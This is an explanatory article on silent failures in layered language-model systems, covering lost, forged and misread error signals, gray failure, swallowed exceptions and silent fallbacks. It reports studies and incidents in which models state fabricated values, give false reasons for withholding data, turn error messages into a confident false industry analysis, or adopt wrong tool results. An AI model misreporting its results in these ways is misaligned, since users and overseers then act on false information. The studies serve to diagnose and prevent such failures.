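# Silent failures and lost or forged error signals in layered AI systems

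## What is a silent failure, and which signals should a layered AI system raise?

A failure is silent when no usable error signal reaches anyone who can act on it. An error signal is anything one part of a system uses to detect that another part has failed: a status code, a missed check-in, a test score, a complaint from a customer. Engineers have struggled with silent failures in storage systems, networks and cloud services for decades. Systems built on large language models (programs that generate text piece by piece) have the same problem because they consist of layers, often from several suppliers, that depend on each other to report failures. If a report is missing or false, the system carries on and its output may be wrong.

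### One request, down and up the stack

In an invented example, a bookkeeper asks the assistant in her firm's accounting software how much a customer, Halden Marine, owes. The true figure is €14,500, spread over two pages of invoices, with €9,400 on page one and €5,100 on page two.

The chat window is the application. It passes her question to the harness, the ordinary code around a language model that builds its input, runs its tool calls and passes on its output. The harness sends the question and a list of tools to the model server, which runs the model on specialized hardware. The model has no access to invoices, so it outputs a request for a tool. The harness gives that request to a tool wrapper, a small program that turns it into a query to an outside service, here another company's invoice database. The records come back by the same route, the harness adds them to the model's input,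 and the model writes an answer for the application to show. Each part that serves the part above it is called a layer.

Between the outside service and the wrapper, the signal is usually an HTTP status code, the three-digit number that web services attach to every reply. A code of 200 means success, codes in the 400s mean a problem with the request, and codes in the 500s mean a fault on the service's side. If no reply comes, the wrapper has to time the wait itself and raise a timeout.

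The wrapper can report an error to the harness or to the model. The Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting models to tools, has a separate channel for each. According to Model Context Protocol's *Errors*, a tool error is formally a successful result that carries the flag "isError: true" and a text for the model to read. A protocol error goes to the surrounding code and never reaches the model. When a tool crashes, the protocol's software kit converts the crash into a flagged result, with the crash message as its text. The model has only that text to work from, so a wrapper that writes "something went wrong" instead of "page two timed out" discards most of the signal.

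The model server also answers the harness with status codes. Anthropic's *Claude API errors* lists 400 for a malformed request, 429 for too many requests, 500 for an internal error, 504 for a timeout and 529 for overload, and gives every response an ID so that engineers can trace it. But a code of 200, which signals success, doesn't guarantee a complete answer. When the server streams its answer piece by piece, an error can occur after the 200 has been sent. Some incomplete answers also count as successes. Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* describes a field in every successful response that records why the model stopped. The model may have finished, hit a length limit, filled its available context or refused. A harness that checks only for the 200 will pass on half an invoice summary as if it were complete.

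The hardware beneath the server should report memory errors it cannot correct and chips that stop responding. The server should then return an error instead of continuing the computation.

One layer up, the harness should return a result that shows the application whether the task finished or stopped early. Anthropic's kit for building agents attaches the stop reason to both successful and failed results, and Anthropic's *stop reasons* tells developers to check it. Harnesses also deliberately handle some errors without reporting them right away. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, retries temporary faults up to ten times before the user sees a message. Finally, the application should state plainly to the bookkeeper when the answer is missing or partial, and if all these signals fail, her complaint is the only one left.

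### Fault, error, failure

Dependability engineering, the study of systems that people can justifiably trust, distinguishes between failures, errors and faults. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines a failure as the event in which the delivered service departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the cause of the error. Many errors never lead to a failure, because the system overwrites the bad state or never uses it.

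Suppose the wrapper has a bug that stops it from handling a timeout on page two. The bug is a fault, and it lies dormant until page two times out. The incomplete list of invoices in the wrapper's memory is then an error. Once the wrapper passes that list to the harness, the wrapper has failed, and its failure is a fault for the harness. The chain repeats at each boundary, and the whole system has failed once the bookkeeper reads "€9,400".

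Avižienis and colleagues also separate signaled failures from unsignaled ones, and they note that a detector can itself fail by raising a false alarm or by raising no alarm during a real failure. Their term "silent failure" can mislead, because they use it for a component that delivers nothing at all. That is often the safest way to fail, since the missing output is easy to notice.

Recent writing on AI systems uses "silent failure" in almost the opposite sense. Wu (2026), in *When Errors Become Narratives*, a preprint about one personal-assistant system, calls a failure silent if its error signal never reaches a human in a form that person can act on. Pandey and Singh (2026), in *FailureAtlas*, call a failure silent if the system returns code 200 and passes every standard health check, yet fails at the task. The two definitions can classify the same failure differently. If the wrapper writes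 the timeout to a log file that nobody opens, an error signal exists, but Wu would still call the failure silent. Wu's definition seems more useful, since an unread log line doesn't help anyone fix the failure.

### What each kind of signal can show

Explicit errors, such as status codes, exceptions and flagged tool results, can identify the component and the cause, but they exist only where a programmer foresaw the fault and wrote a check for it. *Beyond Microservices* (2026) cites a study by Liu and colleagues of 929 bugs in five inference engines, the programs that run language models on servers. Over 35% of the bugs showed up without a crash, for example as wrong output or a hang. A timeout catches a hang, so the truly silent share must be smaller, but this is still a sizable class of bugs that produce no error code by default.

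A component can signal that it is alive by sending a regular pulse, called a heartbeat, and a missing pulse raises the alarm. This catches components that have failed too completely to report an error. But a heartbeat only proves that the code sending it is running. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), a guide to running and evaluating models, warns that a process exit, a reply containing only metadata or a non-empty log is not enough to classify a run. Its checklist starts with a non-empty metrics file and a real piece of generated text, followed by checks on the hardware, storage and software versions, before anyone draws conclusions about the model.

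Measured quality comes closer to what users care about. Pandey and Singh, of the company Metriqual, were testing a gateway, a program that routes requests to several model providers. When two processes served the same conversation at once, each read the history, added a turn and wrote the history back, so the later write erased the other process's turn. Every request returned 200, and response times and error rates did not change. Pandey and Singh noticed the problem only because scores on their benchmark for consistency over long conversations dropped under heavy load. They conclude that the most severe failures in this kind of software are silent, but their catalog of five cases, two of them silent, is limited evidence for such a broad claim. The mechanism is clear enough, and they provide code that reproduces it.

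A measurement gives information only about the property it measures. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (Bai, Waseem and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,030 runs in which seven agent frameworks wrote or repaired code, and confirmed 170 cases where the code passed the functional checks but contained a security hole. It uses "silent failure" only for such cases, a narrower use than Wu's. All the runs used GPT-4o-mini, a small, old model, so the frequency is weak evidence about current systems, but functional tests can miss security holes whichever model writes the code.

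People who read the output can also report failures. Wu describes 22 silent incidents over eight weeks of operation and estimates that human readers caught roughly 70% of them, while more than 4,000 automated tests kept passing. Wu notes that selection explains part of this gap, because anything the tests caught never became a silent incident. Wu and an AI collaborator also classified the incidents without independent annotators. Human reports are slow (the silences lasted from 13 hours to 60 days), and they depend on the reader having some reason for doubt, which the bookkeeper lacks if €9,400 looks about right.

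A language model can also describe its own work, for example by saying "I checked all open invoices." This can help when the flagged tool result mentions a problem, such as a timeout on page two, that the model can repeat to the user. But the model produces this description by the same process and from the same input as its answer, and the description can't reflect a protocol error that never entered the input. The harness's record of which tool calls ran is better evidence that a check took place.

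### Gray failure

A system can have all these signals and still respond to none of them if its failure detector doesn't check the place where the failure has its effects. *Gray Failure* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2017) describes this pattern from incidents in Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. In its model, a system contains an observer, which gathers information about the system's health, and a reactor, which acts on that information, for instance by restarting a machine. "Apps" are programs, people or other systems that use the system from outside and so make their own observations of it. The paper calls a mismatch between the observer's view and an app's view "differential observability". A gray failure occurs when at least one app finds the system unhealthy but the observer finds it healthy.

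| | Observer finds the system healthy | Observer finds the system unhealthy |
|---|---|---|
| **App finds it healthy** | No failure, or a fault still too minor to notice | Early warning, with repair before users suffer; or a false alarm |
| **App finds it unhealthy** | **Gray failure**: users suffer and no repair starts | Crash or other open failure; repair starts |

Their simplest example is a program whose request-handling module is stuck while its heartbeat module keeps running. Clients get no service, but the failure detector reports that the machine is healthy. In a real Azure case, virtual machines (simulated computers that customers rent) lost most of their network connection because of problems such as a driver bug. The detector still received their heartbeats through a local route on the host computer that bypassed the broken network, so recovery didn't begin until a customer complained.

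Gray failures also develop over time. A memory leak starts as a minor fault that the system suppresses, then slows the service for users while the observer still reports it as healthy, and ends in a visible crash. In another Azure incident, this cycle repeated. A storage server was short of space, but because of a reporting bug, the storage manager did not detect this and continued to send it data until it crashed. After the server rebooted, it counted as healthy, so the manager sent more data. Eventually a detector flagged the repeated reboots and took the server out of service. The loss of its storage put pressure on the remaining healthy servers, and more of them began to fail in the same way.

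Since one system can be an app for another, this failure model applies at every boundary of an AI stack. For example, the harness is an app of the model server, and the server's operator may see nothing wrong on the dashboard even when the harness is having problems.

### Lost, forged and misread signals

Error signals go wrong in three ways, and the bookkeeper's request can illustrate each of them.

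An error signal is lost when no component raises it, or when a layer drops it or removes the information about its cause before passing it on. For example, a request for the second page of a list times out, and the wrapper discards the exception and returns the first page as if it were the full list.

A signal is forged if something other than the event it reports produced it. Suppose the request for page two times out again, but now the wrapper labels the reply "complete: true" because a programmer wrote that value into every reply. Signals can be forged this way without an attacker, but an attacker can also forge them.

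A misread signal is real and arrives, but the layer that receives it interprets it wrongly. For example, the database responds to the request for page two with code 429, which means "too many requests, try again later", but the wrapper treats any code other than 200 as the end of the list.

The bookkeeper reads "€9,400" each time, so the symptom gives no clue to the cause, but the repairs differ. Forwarding the wrapper's errors more faithfully would fix the lost timeout but not the hard-coded label. Real incidents also mix the types. During the 60-day silence that Wu describes, the operating system was blocking the diagnostic tools. That refusal was lost because the tools returned only empty output, which the diagnosis then misread and recorded as normal.

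### Why language models make this harder

Conventional software often stops on bad input even when nobody planned for it. A program that expects a number and receives an error page will usually crash, and the crash signals the error. A language model accepts any text, including an error page, half a list or an empty result, and returns grammatical prose, so a broken input need not stop the system. Wu calls the worst outcome, in which the system turns an internal error into fluent false output, "fail-plausible". A follow-up study, *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026), contrasts this with gray failure, in which the observer gets no signal rather than a counterfeit one.

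Ordinary variation in a model's answers also helps hide failures. The same question can produce differently worded answers on different days, so a slightly worse answer is weak evidence of a fault. Pandey and Singh make this point about their vanished conversation turns, since a reply written without the missing turn was only slightly less coherent. Engineers can sometimes distinguish damage from variation, with effort. *Continuous Discovery of Vulnerabilities in LLM Serving Systems with Fuzzing* (2026) presents GRIEF, a tool that looks for bugs in model servers by sending generated sequences of requests. It replays a suspicious request and finds the first token (a word or piece of a word) where the two outputs differ. If the original token was still nearly as probable as the new one in the replay, GRIEF treats the difference as harmless numerical noise, but it treats a large gap in probability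 as evidence of a real fault in the server. This test requires access to the model's probabilities, which a bookkeeper using a chat window does not have.

Her case is not even a gray failure under the definition of Huang and colleagues. She takes €9,400 for a good answer and the dashboards are green, so the system falls in the cell of the table where both sides find it healthy. It is reasonable to say that nothing in that cell has failed, or nothing that matters yet, for cloud infrastructure, but not for a system that answers in prose. The wrong figure will stand until someone compares it with the ledger. That comparison is an end-to-end check, which tests the final result against what was asked for.

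## How do error signals get lost between layers?

An error signal crosses a boundary between layers only if the code below passes it up and the code above reads it. This can fail in at least five ways. A handler can catch an error and discard it. Successive layers can drop the information about an error's cause. A component can switch to a substitute without reporting it. A layer can mark an incomplete result as successful. Finally, a job may never start, so it reports nothing.

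### Caught and discarded

When an operation fails, most modern programming languages raise an exception, a signal that interrupts the normal flow of the program. The exception travels up through the code that called the operation until it meets a handler, a block of code that deals with it. If there is no handler, the program stops with an error message. The wrapper that fetches the bookkeeper's invoices might contain this Python code:

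```
def open_invoices(customer):
    invoices = []
    try:
        for page in (1, 2):
            invoices += fetch(customer, page)
    except TimeoutError:
        log.warning("fetch failed")
    return invoices
```

The first pass through the loop adds the invoices from page one. On the second pass, the request times out and the program jumps to the "except" handler, which writes a line to a log. The function then returns a list that holds only the invoices from page one. The harness receives an ordinary list, so it cannot detect the failure.

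Programmers often have a decent reason for writing an almost empty exception handler, since one slow page shouldn't crash the whole assistant. Some languages also encourage it. Java's compiler rejects code that neither catches nor declares certain exceptions, and an almost empty handler is the quickest way to get the code to compile.

The classic evidence on such handlers predates language models. In *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures*, Yuan, Luo and colleagues (2014) studied a random sample of 198 user-reported failures in five widely used data storage and processing systems. They classed 48 as catastrophic, meaning that all or most users lost access or data. In 92% of these, the software detected and explicitly signaled an initial, survivable error, but bad handling then made it catastrophic. Handlers that ignored the error or only logged it accounted for 25% of the catastrophic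 failures.

One of these cases happened in HBase, a database that splits a region of a table in two when the region grows too large. A flaky file system made the split fail with an exception. The handler wrote "split failed" to the log and carried on. By then the database had deleted its record of the old region and the new regions didn't exist, so the data was lost. The developers fixed the bug by making the handler retry the split.

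Only one of the 48 catastrophic failures showed up as an incorrect result. The others were mostly crashes, hangs and data loss, which people notice. So Yuan and colleagues give strong evidence that mishandled errors are dangerous, but little about how long they stay hidden. They also point out that their sample leaves out the many errors that handlers dealt with correctly. Another 8% of the catastrophic failures came from handlers that caught too many kinds of exception and shut the whole system down over a minor one, which is a reason not to crash at every error.

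The developers had logged nearly all of the ignored errors, but this did not solve the problem because a single failure produced a median of 824 log messages. To catch bad error handlers before they do harm, Yuan and colleagues wrote a simple program that flags handlers that are empty, only log the error, still contain a "TODO" note, or shut a system down too readily. It found 121 new bugs and 379 bad practices in nine systems, and the developers confirmed or fixed 143 of them.

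Language models now write a lot of code, including error handlers. *AIRA* (Parris, 2026), a single-author preprint, compared 955 files attributed to AI tools with 955 human-written files of similar size in the same languages. An automated scanner found 263 cases of suppressed exceptions in the AI files and 185 in the human ones. Parris suggests that training rewards code that runs to the end over code that crashes, but the study doesn't test this. Parris also designed the scanner. The files weren't matched by purpose, so the gap could partly reflect different kinds of software. The human files did worse on one check, for unsupervised background tasks, so the scanner doesn't always flag AI code more often.

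### Twenty-two incidents in one assistant

Wu studied a personal assistant that runs on one Mac and sends its messages through WhatsApp and Discord. It has about 40 scheduled jobs and uses models from eight providers. Wu included an incident if it reached production between April 9 and June 2, 2026, if every automated indicator stayed green for a time during it, and if it ended with a full written analysis. Each analysis traces the causes from the first event to what the user saw, and distinguishes the trigger, the flaw that spread the damage, and whatever hid it.

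Wu first sorted the incidents by the job that had failed, but the same mechanisms kept appearing in unrelated jobs. The final scheme has five classes, based on how the error escaped notice:

| Class | What happens | Incidents |
|---|---|---|
| A. Environment quirks | Correct code meets an operating system or messaging app that behaves differently from the developer's machine | 1, plus 6 smaller events |
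| B. Wrong design assumptions | Code relies on a file location or data format that differs in production | 4 |
| C. Swallowing and dilution | A layer discards an error, or several layers strip it of its cause | 5 |
| D. Chained fabrication | A language model turns error text or stray context into false prose | 4 |
| E. Omissions and blind spots | Nobody carries out a deployment step, or something blocks a diagnostic tool and its empty output looks normal | 8 |

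The counts describe one system with one human operator, and they leave out every failure that was still silent when the study ended. Nobody independent checked the classification, and Wu's AI collaborator, Anthropic's Claude, helped build the assistant, co-wrote the incident analyses and drafted the paper under Wu's supervision. The mechanisms are more useful than the counts because all 22 analyses are public and readers can judge each mechanism on its own.

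Two of the swallowed errors occurred in the assistant's own daily audit. In one, a function that summarized the audit counted only checks with the status "fail". Checks that crashed received the status "error", which the function ignored, so the audit could report no problems even when many checks had crashed. In the other, the code for 67 checks was stored under a field name that the audit program did not read, so the program ran empty code for each check instead. Empty code raises no exception, so all 67 checks passed for months. Someone discovered the error after deliberately breaking the system to prove that a new check worked, and the check did not fail.

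### A cause removed hop by hop

Discarding an error takes one bad handler, but a cause can also disappear gradually, with each layer making a reasonable cut. For two days in a row, the assistant's evening digest failed with the message "HTTP 502: Bad Gateway". The system had stopped sending requests to its main model provider after repeated failures and had switched to a second one. Earlier jobs had already used up that provider's free quota for the day. The provider's reply contained this explanation, but it then passed through three programs:

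| Program | What it received | What it passed on |
|---|---|---|
| Adapter, which translates requests for each provider | The provider's reply, with the cause in its body | A 502 error with that reply wrapped inside |
| Proxy, between the adapter and the jobs | The 502 error and its body | The short text of the error, without the body |
| Client, the code of the digest job | The short text | "HTTP 502: Bad Gateway" |

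Code 502 means that an intermediate server received an invalid response from the server behind it. Someone who sees only this code will probably suspect an outage, and might wait or restart something. Neither would have fixed the underlying problem, which was a schedule that let the daytime jobs use up the evening's quota.

Wu counts this as a silent failure even though an alert arrived, because the alert contained nothing anyone could act on. Wu concedes that other observers might classify two or three of the incidents differently. Including this one seems fair, since the person waiting for the digest could already see that it was missing.

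No program in this chain made an obvious mistake. A short error text is easier to read than a raw reply, and some layers remove details on purpose, as firewalls do when they filter network error messages. But removing details is harmless only if another layer keeps the cause of the error, and the client's author could not know that the proxy had already dropped the body of the reply.

A layer can also replace an error's real cause with a wrong one. *A Taxonomy of Runtime Faults in Model Context Protocol Servers* (2026) sorts 833 faults that developers discussed in public code repositories. In one, a client requested a prompt that didn't exist. The server correctly raised a "not found" error, but an intermediate layer converted it into "internal error". The original error would lead the caller to correct the name, while the new one suggests that the server is broken and that the same request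 might work later.

### Silent fallbacks

A fallback is a substitute that takes over when the preferred option fails. It is good engineering if the system reports the switch, but a silent fallback removes the symptom without fixing the fault.

One component of Wu's assistant looked for a registry file in three locations. The deployment process had put the file in a fourth, so the component switched to a mode without filtering and stayed in it for five days. It logged the switch, but nobody read the log line. A related feature that should have recorded health scores for other parts of the system never ran. The tests for the search function passed throughout because the programmer had arranged the test files using the same wrong assumption about the registry's location.

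A fallback can also spread a single mistake widely. In another incident, an automated tool inserted the same faulty line into eight scripts. All eight then skipped the new validation because of a fail-open guard, which lets work through when its own check crashes.

A crash would have revealed the missing registry on the first day, but crashing isn't always better. The bookkeeper would probably prefer an answer from a second model to no answer. She would need to know about the switch, though, if the second model made more mistakes or used last week's data. The assistant's output didn't mention the switch, so the only evidence of it in those five days was a log line.

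### A success status on an incomplete result

A status code covers only the work that its own layer handles. When the invoice database returns page one with a 200, that code is correct for the page-one request. The error arises when the wrapper treats the 200 as success for a larger request, such as "all open invoices".

Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan (2026), in *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction*, looked for this pattern in ToolUniverse, a platform that connects AI agents to scientific databases and software. They called a failure silent if the tool call appeared to succeed, the information was insufficient for the task, and neither the agent nor the user received adequate notice of the gap. They divided the path into four parts: the underlying tool, then its API (the interface through which other programs use it), the ToolUniverse wrapper and finally the agent.

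They used a language model to list possible failures in each tool. It read the documentation, release notes and bug reports, looking for mismatches between the website, the API and the wrapper. To test each possible failure, they gave an agent running on a small Gemini model a concrete scientific question, without any hint that something might be missing. If the first run showed the failure, they asked four more questions, with different inputs where possible; otherwise, they asked two more. An automated judge classified the results. Two authors then rechecked 198 test cases across 15 tools by hand.

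They confirmed 91 silent failures, of which they placed 52 in the API layer and 25 in the wrapper. The other 14 included limits of the tools themselves, misreadings by the agent, and three cases that the authors could not place. Some of the examples:

- Searches of EMDB, a databank of molecular structures with more than 61,000 entries, returned at most 1,000 results. An agent could take the capped list for the whole collection.
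- The API of BV-BRC, a database of bacterial and viral genomes, returned measures of how complete and how contaminated a genome was. The wrapper dropped them, so a poor genome looked like any other.
- ClinVar collects reports on whether genetic variants cause disease. Its API marked which reports counted toward the overall classification, and the wrapper left that mark out.
- For some studies on ClinicalTrials.gov, the website stated "No Results Posted", while the agent received a success status and an empty field.

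An empty field can mean that a trial has no results, that nobody has posted them yet, or that the query failed. In a similar case from the Model Context Protocol study, a note-taking tool found its notes when an address contained a hyphen. When the same address contained an underscore instead, the tool returned an empty result without raising an error, even though the notes existed.

Singh and colleagues warn that their 91 failures in 198 cases don't give a failure rate for scientific tools, because the cases began as suspected failures. They also use the term more broadly than most engineering work does. Some of the 91 are functions that a website offers but its API lacks, which isn't quite the same as a lost error signal. Missing data or fields were the most common problem, with 38 occurrences, while only four involved error handling or a false declaration of success. The split between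 API and wrapper gaps is also approximate. For example, the paper classifies an analysis function of KEGG, a database of biological systems, as a wrapper gap, although it describes the function as absent from the API itself.

The audit is still good evidence that information disappears before it reaches the model. In such cases a better model would not help much, because it would receive the same shortened list. The problem also occurs outside biology. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) measured silent faults in 15 real APIs.

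Wu describes an extreme form of success without content, in which every reply arrived empty for 13 hours. The assistant had finished a task and saved a "task complete" note in a file called HEARTBEAT.md. The model treated this as an ordinary file name, but the surrounding software reserved that file for its heartbeat function, and any text in it switched the function on. From then on, the software instructed the model to answer with a fixed code word if nothing needed attention. The gateway, which sends messages to the user, removed that code word from outgoing messages because it was meant for machines. The model answered the user's messages with only the code word, so the user received empty replies.

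Every component did what its designers intended. The gateway had no rule that treated an empty reply to a human question as an error, so there was no error signal for any layer to pass on. Wu's repair blocks the model from writing to files that control the software around it.

### Jobs that never run

A monitor that searches logs for errors can detect a job that fails, but it will miss a job that never starts, because that job writes nothing to the log.

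In Wu's system, a new daily analysis never ran, although it had been programmed, tested, added to the job list and deployed. As the last step, someone had to remember to add a line to crontab, the table that sets which programs the operating system starts and when, and nobody did. Two safeguards could have caught the omission, but both had bugs. A check before deployment looked for only one of the two warnings that indicated a mismatch between the job list and the schedule. The program that installed schedule entries didn't check whether the installation had worked, and it compared the number of entries so loosely that it could report success after the system had rejected the change.

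The safeguard itself can also stop working. In the same system, a malformed character made a text-processing command in a monitoring script abort, and the script's settings then made the whole script exit. It stayed down for seven days because nothing was monitoring it.

To detect an absence, a system needs a record of what should have happened. Wu's repair was a program that compares the declared jobs with the actual schedule at every audit and treats any missing entry as an error. This comparison proves that a job is on the schedule, but not that it ran or that its output was any good.

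### What a good error message carries

The incidents suggest that an error message passed between layers should include the error's cause, its origin, whether a retry is safe, and what is missing from the result.

After the 502 incident, Wu adopted the rule that every layer must preserve the cause it receives from below. A layer may add its own description, but it should attach the original error, because the layer that reports an error is often not the one that failed. Wu would have known where to look if the message had said "Quota exhausted at the second provider" instead of "Bad Gateway", which pointed to the programs in between. If the original text contains passwords or private data, a layer can pass on a safe summary with an ID that engineers can use to find the full record.

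A reported cause is most useful when it is specific enough to suggest the next step. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026), which draws lessons from building such an agent, recommends sorting errors into categories and attaching recovery instructions to each. After a failed edit, "re-read the file and retry your edit with current content" works much better than "try again". The instructions must also match the agent's tools, because advice to use an unavailable tool can send the agent into a loop of further errors.

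Whether a retry is safe depends on what the failed request was supposed to do. Reading page two of the invoices again changes nothing. But if the connection timed out while the assistant was sending Halden Marine an invoice, the service may have sent it and lost only the confirmation, in which case a retry bills the customer twice. Engineers call an operation idempotent if repeating it has the same effect as doing it once. A service can make sending idempotent by giving each request a unique number and ignoring duplicates. The error message should state whether this protection exists.

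*SHIELDA* (2025), a scheme for handling exceptions in agent workflows, treats these decisions separately. Each of its patterns specifies an immediate response, whether the workflow continues, skips the step or stops, and whether the system compensates for effects that have already occurred. It retries a failed tool call, pausing between attempts. For a timeout in an outside service, it has four patterns, which either skip the step or stop the workflow, with or without compensation. The harness can choose among these four only if the error includes enough information about the state in which the failure left the service.

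The last item, what is missing, is the easiest to forget because a partial result looks like a result. The wrapper in the bookkeeper's case could return page one together with this message:

> The invoice database did not respond to the request for page 2 of 2 within 30 seconds. The attached list contains only page 1, so any total will be too low. The request was read-only, so it is safe to repeat.

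The wrapper should also send these facts as separate fields, such as "complete: false" and "missing pages: 2", with values based on what actually happened. The harness can then retry page two, or prevent the answer from being presented as a full balance, without relying on the model to interpret the sentence correctly.

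## What does a language model do with an error or a wrong result?

If the wrapper sends that message, the model's input includes a notice that page two is missing. But wrappers often send something less helpful. They may put the error text in a field meant for data, such as "balance: 504 Gateway Timeout", or send the invoices from page one in the usual format with a success status, so that nothing in the input indicates a fault.

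A language model produces whatever its training makes likely after its input, and an answer usually follows a question. So the model will report a failure only if something in the input makes that more likely than an answer. A clear error message generally does this, at least when the model only has to look something up. Error text in a data field does it less reliably, and a wrong figure in the right format gives the model little sign that anything failed.

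### Explicit errors

In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) tested how a model responds when a tool gives it nothing usable. They wrote 1,024 questions about fictional company systems, such as the balance of a particular account, so the model couldn't know the answers from training. The model had to call a tool, which returned the same unusable reply however often the model retried. Of the eight kinds of reply, two had the status "error" and six had the status "ok" but contained no usable value.

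They called a response dishonest if it stated a value without a warning or gave a false reason for withholding one. An example of a false reason is "I am not able to access account balances" from a model whose tool exists to look up balances. A response that repeated a garbled value such as "#Zx!!" also counted, so not every "fabrication" in the study is an invented number. The main results come from Gemini 2.5 Flash, a fairly small model from 2025, with a prompt that told it to base its answer on the tool's value:

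| Tool's reply | Status | Dishonest responses |
|---|---|---|
| Server error | error | 0.0% |
| Timeout | error | 0.0% |
| Value replaced by "[REDACTED]" | ok | 45.3% |
| Corrupted value | ok | 23.3% |
| Outdated or unavailable value | ok | 18.6% |
| Required field missing | ok | 14.0% |
| Empty result | ok | 8.1% |
| Reply cut off before the value | ok | 3.5% |

Each row covers 86 questions. With a neutral prompt that didn't mention tool output, the rate for each of the two explicit errors was 1.2% (one response in 86). So the model rarely turned explicit errors into confident answers, and a wrapper that forwards them faithfully prevents most of the problem in this setting. The model went wrong most often when something stood where the value belonged, even if it was only the word "[REDACTED]". It gave a value together with a warning in only one of 5,111 responses.

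The breakdown by type of reply is based on this one model. A larger Gemini model assigned the labels, and a human annotator checked only 30 of them. Still, the gap between the two statuses is so wide that labeling errors are unlikely to explain it.

Reporting an error is easier than working around it. In *When Tools Fail*, Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026) built ToolMaze, a set of 400 tasks in which an agent has to chain several simulated tools, for example to look up a share price and convert it to euros. They made a tool fail either explicitly, for instance with a 404 error, or implicitly, with a well-formed reply whose content was wrong. Each fault either affected only the first call or was permanent. Recovery meant retrying after a temporary fault and switching to another tool after a permanent one, or stopping if no other tool could do the job.

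Across nine models, agents recovered from an average of 81% of the temporary explicit faults and 38% of the permanent ones. For implicit faults, the rates were about 28% and 18%. The temporary faults allow the cleanest comparison because the remedy for both kinds is to call the tool again. An agent usually has no reason to do that when it gets a wrong number instead of an error code.

The prompt in those runs warned the agents that tools might fail. Without this warning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 77% of tasks when the tools worked but only 6% when there was a temporary implicit fault. With the warning, its completion rate on tasks with the fault rose to 28%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's rose from 7% to 43%. So agents fail these tasks partly because they don't expect tools to return wrong results.

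Recovery from errors may improve only slowly as models get larger. Zhu and colleagues compared six models of different sizes with public parameters. A tenfold increase in size was associated with a gain of about 18 percentage points in ordinary task completion, but only about 5 points in recovery. This is weak evidence for a trend, because the six models came from several developers and differed in much more than size.

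### How an error message became an industry analysis

Wu describes an incident that started with one malformed character. Every night, a job called "dream" had a language model extract noteworthy points, or "signals", from about 290 notes. A later model call then looked for connections between the signals. One night, the job failed as follows:

1. The scraped text in a note contained a lone surrogate, which is half of a two-part character code and invalid by itself.
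2. The program that wrote the request for the model raised an exception at this character and left the request truncated.
3. The adapter received the fragment and correctly rejected it as malformed, with HTTP code 400 and the message "Bad JSON".
4. The extraction step printed this message to the same output stream as its results. The script that had started the step captured the stream and saved the message in the cache of signals.
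5. The later model call received the error messages, with instructions to find connections across different fields. It wrote a confident analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis", although the company, which hosts AI models, was having no such crisis.
6. The assistant sent this analysis to the user as a routine digest.

This is the clearest example of what Wu calls fail-plausible output. A real error signal arrived, but the script stored it as data, so the model received it as something to interpret. Wu suggests that the model described trouble at a platform because that was the most probable story to fit the vocabulary of error codes. This seems plausible, because the prompt asked for a theme and failure was the only one available.

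To see why a small change broke the chain, it helps to know that Unix-like systems, including the Mac that runs this assistant, give each program two text outputs. Standard output is for results, and standard error is for diagnostics. A script can capture another program's standard output and use it as a value. In simplified form, the faulty code worked like this:

```
log() { echo "$1"; }
signals=$(extract_signals)
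```

The second line stores everything that the extraction step prints to standard output, including its log messages. Wu's repair added a redirection to the logging function:

```
log() { echo "$1" >&2; }
```

The characters ">&2" send the message to standard error, which the script doesn't capture. After this change, step 4 could no longer happen, whatever had gone wrong earlier. Wu also made the program clean up malformed characters, but that alone would have stopped only this fault. The script would have saved the error message from the next fault in the same way.

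Even with the redirection, the cache lacks the signals from the failed request, and if nobody reads standard error, the failure is silent again. Losing the error signal is bad, but at least the user doesn't see a report of a crisis that never happened.

Text outside a data field can mislead a model in the same way. In another of Wu's incidents, the assistant stored a system alert in the chat history as an ordinary message. When the user asked an unrelated question 36 minutes later, the model replied that it had received the alert and told the user to change a security setting on the computer. In a third incident, the model received a list of research papers with no label explaining its purpose. It inferred that the user's own project had been released and announced a version number that existed only in an internal log.

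Wu now labels the origin of text before it enters a prompt and removes alerts from the chat history. The prompts also forbid certain kinds of claims. After these changes, the suspect patterns, such as long causal chains and claims of necessity, became 53% to 92% less frequent in the affected job. But the measurement did not count false statements directly.

### A review that no model wrote

Ordinary code can produce the same effect. Wu's assistant also sent a weekly review that a language model was supposed to write. When the model call failed, a fallback program filtered the source material line by line and sent the leftover headings as if they were the review. It then wrote "llm": true to a status file, because the programmer had hard-coded that value.

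The status was therefore a forged signal. Five other problems in the same code helped hide the failure, and the headings looked enough like a review to pass casual inspection for weeks. Wu groups this incident with the fabricated analysis. That stretches the definition of fail-plausible a little, because no model turned the error into prose. The incident still shows that a better model wouldn't have helped. The program should have written the status only after checking the result of the model call.

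### Wrong results in the right format

When a tool returns a well-formed but wrong result, the model can only notice by comparing it with something else, such as its own knowledge or another tool call. According to *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, Sun and colleagues reported in 2024 that agents miss silent tool errors. They also found that a warning and a checklist help with simple errors.

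Yang, Song and colleagues (*Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, 2026) ran a larger test with 14 models and three tools. They let each tool produce a correct result, then changed only the part that mattered for the answer. The table shows how often the agents carried a plausible false result into their final answers. The last column covers only items that the model had answered correctly without the tool in at least two of three attempts.

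| Tool and task | Example of a false result | Adopted, all items | Adopted, items the model knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search, 418 factual questions | A former German chancellor instead of the current one | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Sub-agent (a second model that summarizes documents for the first) | A claim that a well-known network design uses a different mechanism | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Code executor, 300 arithmetic problems | A number scaled up or down by a factor of up to two, with its sign reversed in half of the problems | 35.5% | 33.5% |

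Even when the search results gave an unrelated value, such as "11" as the name of the German chancellor, the agents adopted it in 12.6% of cases.

Trusting a search result over memory is often sensible, but the experiment corrupts every result. The 14 models answered only 55% of the factual questions correctly without searching, while six of them averaged 94% with correct search results, so an agent that ignored its tools would do much worse in ordinary use. The adoption rates therefore show how agents behave once a tool is wrong, and the damage in practice depends on how often tools are wrong.

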